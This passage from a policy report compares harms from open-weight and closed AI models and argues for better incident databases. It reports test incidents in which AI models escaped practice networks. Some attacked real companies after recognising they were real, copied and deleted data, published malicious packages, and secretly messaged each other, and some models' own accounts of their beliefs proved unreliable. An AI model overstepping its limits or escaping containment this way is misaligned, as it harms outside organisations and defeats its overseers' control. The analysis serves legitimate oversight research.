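The officials grouped open models with resold access, so their wording doesn't show how much each contributed. Some attackers who lost one could presumably switch to the other.

The attacks became faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not more sophisticated. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers exploited only known weaknesses and that the agents' tools offered "no new capability". Cheaper attacks still add risk, because a hospital that has left an old server unprotected for years is more likely to be attacked when searching for such servers costs almost nothing.

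The rise seems to have been sudden. On 22 September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that nobody had yet observed an increase in attacks comparable to the record rate at which software makers were issuing fixes. Strong open models had come out that summer, but the frameworks were spreading too. One framework, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October, but knowing which framework attackers used doesn't show which model they ran with it.

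The security company CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. Eric Loui, one of its analysts, told a conference in November that older open models, such as those from DeepSeek, work well enough for many attackers because the models' safeguards are easy to overcome. Loui also described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, in which an agent with very basic instructions found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes. Johnson doesn't clearly identify the model used, so that case can't be assigned to either group.

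Abuse imagery is more closely linked to open weights. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child sexual abuse material, assessed about 11,000 AI-generated images from one dark-web forum and judged almost 3,000 of them illegal. It warned that offenders could download everything they needed and make images offline, where no company could detect them. People can also make such images with hosted models. In January 2026 the social network X restricted its chatbot Grok after users had made sexualised images of women and children. Because X hosted Grok, it could change the service for all users.

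Fraud is harder to trace to a particular model, because a fraudster can write a convincing email with almost any current model and the email rarely shows which one was used. SecurityWeek reported an FBI alert that criminals were using generative AI for financial fraud on a large scale.

### Misuse of closed models

Companies that host models publish their own accounts of misuse. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that a group linked to China used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and broke into a few. The group could have run a Chinese open model on its own machines, where Anthropic couldn't have watched it, but it probably used Claude because Claude was better at the work.

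Check Point Research (2026) found criminals discussing the same trade-off on a forum. One user recommended commercial models because they were effective and their restrictions were easy to remove, while another advised people to run open models themselves to avoid monitoring.

The law firm Mishcon de Reya examined a year of Anthropic's data on misuse, which showed an 8.6 percent fall in the use of Claude to improve phishing messages. The firm took this as a sign that attackers had moved on to more serious uses. They may also have moved to other models, whose misuse Anthropic cannot see. The firm acknowledges that the data probably understates what the most capable attackers are doing.

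The companies also count different things. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, including ones involved in scams, hacking and covert influence campaigns. In a February 2026 report, Google described attempts by researchers and private companies to copy Gemini's abilities through distillation, which breaks Google's terms of service. This copying mainly harms Google, and a developer whose licence permits distillation wouldn't record it as misuse. Adding OpenAI's networks, Anthropic's campaigns and Google's copying attempts would give a meaningless total.

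### Models that broke into outside systems during tests

Developers test a model's hacking skills by asking it to find a hidden piece of information on a practice network. They usually turn off some safeguards first to see the most the model can do. In 2026 several models left the practice network and attacked real organisations.

| Model | Release status at the time | What it did | Would duties that begin at release have applied? |
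|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Unreleased | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | No |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Probably unreleased | Entered one company's systems, copied user data and deleted records | Probably not |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Probably unreleased | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed | Probably not |
| Anthropic's internal research model | Internal only | Entered one company's application, then stopped | No |
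| OpenAI's Internal Model 1 | Internal only | Did most of the hacking of Hugging Face | No |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | Released two days before the breach | Copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset | Unclear |
| Models from Google and Meta | Unclear | Reached real systems | Unclear |

In Anthropic's four cases, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfigured network gave it access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) considered the Opus 4.7 case the most serious of the first three. The fictional target shared its name with a real company, and the model attacked that company in four runs. In all four, it recognised that the system was real but continued the attack.

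Anthropic says it regularly runs the tests before release. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January, about a month before that model came out. The exact dates of the Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 incidents are less clear, so classifying them as pre-release relies on Anthropic's description of the tests.

OpenAI's models, which hadn't been given an open internet connection, found a previously unknown flaw in software on OpenAI's own network and used it to reach the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that agents working on separate tasks had also begun leaving each other messages, which OpenAI hadn't intended. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed. Some agents looked for the answers on Hugging Face, where they ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained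 a limited amount of private data.

OpenAI (2026) described the main model as a research prototype that it never intended to release. A rule that applies only from release would not have covered it, however dangerous it became. The voluntary US review has the same gap, because developers submit models they are preparing to release.

GPT-5.6 Sol is a harder case because a regulator would have to decide whether duties for the released model also covered the copies running inside OpenAI. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that a limited preview began on 26 June. Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026) gave 9 July as the public launch date, and Tarre's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 models with new coding push* (2026) confirmed the launch the next day. The model was therefore on the market when the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, but the copies involved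 were internal ones with weaker safeguards than customers' copies had.

In another OpenAI accident at about the same time, a model left its test environment and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) called this a separate incident with a pre-release model, while Fortune (2026) identified the model as the same unreleased one that had attacked Hugging Face. A list of incidents could therefore count one model twice.

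CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three. A test can take place before or after release, so we can't tell from these cases whether a release-based rule would have applied. We also can't tell whether the Meta model was open or closed just from knowing that Meta made it.

AISI also had an accident while testing seven models in 122 runs. It had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off the developers' filters to match what a capable human attacker could do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions online. UKTN (2026) reports that agents in the tests tried to deceive real people and to attack software that other programs rely on. AISI warned that harm can also come from "capable agents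 operating in an internal research or privileged-access setting".

These accidents complicate the argument for testing open models before release, because testers run the model without some of its safeguards. A rule that requires more testing should also require developers to check that the test network is isolated.

### Why the cases can't simply be counted

Anthropic found its incidents by searching its own records. The first search, of 141,006 test runs, found three incidents but missed a fourth. A later search covered about 481 million transcripts. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed the intrusions. If someone had run the same tests with a downloaded model and kept no records, probably nobody would have found out.

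The developer of an open model usually can't search for misuse, because the records of its use are on other people's machines. A company that hosts a model can search, but it also decides what to publish. Suppose criminals use closed models in 1,000 attacks and open models in another 1,000. The companies detect 300 of the attacks with closed models and publish 30, while investigators publicly identify an open model in 10 of the attacks with open models. The published cases would make closed models look three times as dangerous as open ones. If the companies had published only five cases, open models would look twice as dangerous as closed ones.

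Even accurate totals would need adjusting for how much people use each kind of model. If people committed twice as many crimes with closed models as with open-weight ones, but closed models had ten times as many users, closed models would have one-fifth as many crimes per user.

Resold access makes attribution harder for closed models too. The company may see only the reseller's account, which could combine requests from many customers. It might record dozens of offenders as one, or notice nothing unusual.

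A company's explanation of an incident can also change. In July Anthropic thought the test setup was more at fault for its incidents than the models' behaviour. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had behaved recklessly and had dismissed evidence that their targets were real. Its earlier explanation had relied too much on what Claude said it believed. Anyone who classified the cases from the first report would have had to reclassify them within weeks.

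### What an incident database would need

Comparing open and closed models would require a database with more than the developer's name and a description of the harm. The Hugging Face breach and the attack in Argentina show how much the available information varies.

| What to record | Hugging Face breach | Attack in Argentina |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model and version | Internal Model 1 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Not clearly identified |
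| Whether the weights were public on that date | No | Unknown |
| How the user got access | Inside the developer | Unknown |
| State of the safeguards | Reduced for testing | Unknown |
| What the model did without human help | Most of the intrusion | Found and exploited a weakness |
| Who discovered the incident | Hugging Face, and OpenAI separately | Unclear |

A database should also record how confident investigators are about which model the attacker used. And it should record whether the attacker could have done the same with another model or ordinary tools, because otherwise it would measure how often criminals use a model but not how much risk the model adds.

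The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by a non-profit, lists the alleged developer, deployer and victims of each incident. These details aren't enough to compare open and closed models, because some developers, including OpenAI and Meta, have both. The database also relies heavily on news reports, so it misses incidents that nobody noticed or made public. Mandatory reports from developers, such as those California requires, would fill some gaps for closed models but fewer for open ones, because developers are less likely to know about incidents involving their open models.

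The best information would probably come from people who investigate attacks afterwards. They can sometimes recover an attacker's files and identify the model used, even if its developer wasn't monitoring its use. The NCSC currently describes cases involving open models and cases involving resold access together. Even rough counts of each, and of the cases it couldn't assign to either, would be more useful.

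### Which harms depend on open weights

The cases can't be counted, but we can consider whether each kind of harm would have happened if every developer had kept its weights private. Offenders who make abuse images offline would not have had image generators that no company can monitor or switch off. Their use of these generators is the strongest evidence of harm from open weights, although weak controls on a hosted service can lead to some of the same harm.

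Keeping the weights private might have made the autumn's cyberattacks more expensive, but the attackers could still have bought resold access. The record links those attacks to cheap, poorly controlled access, which open weights provide but criminals can also get in other ways. The espionage campaign with Claude depended more on capability, since the attackers accepted the risk of being monitored to use a strong closed model.

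The accidents at Anthropic and OpenAI happened because capable models were running with reduced safeguards on networks that weren't properly isolated. They didn't depend on open weights, and requiring open developers to follow the same rules as closed ones wouldn't have prevented them. OpenAI expects open models to reach comparable capabilities soon. Anyone who downloads such a model could then have a similar accident, and the developer might never learn of it.
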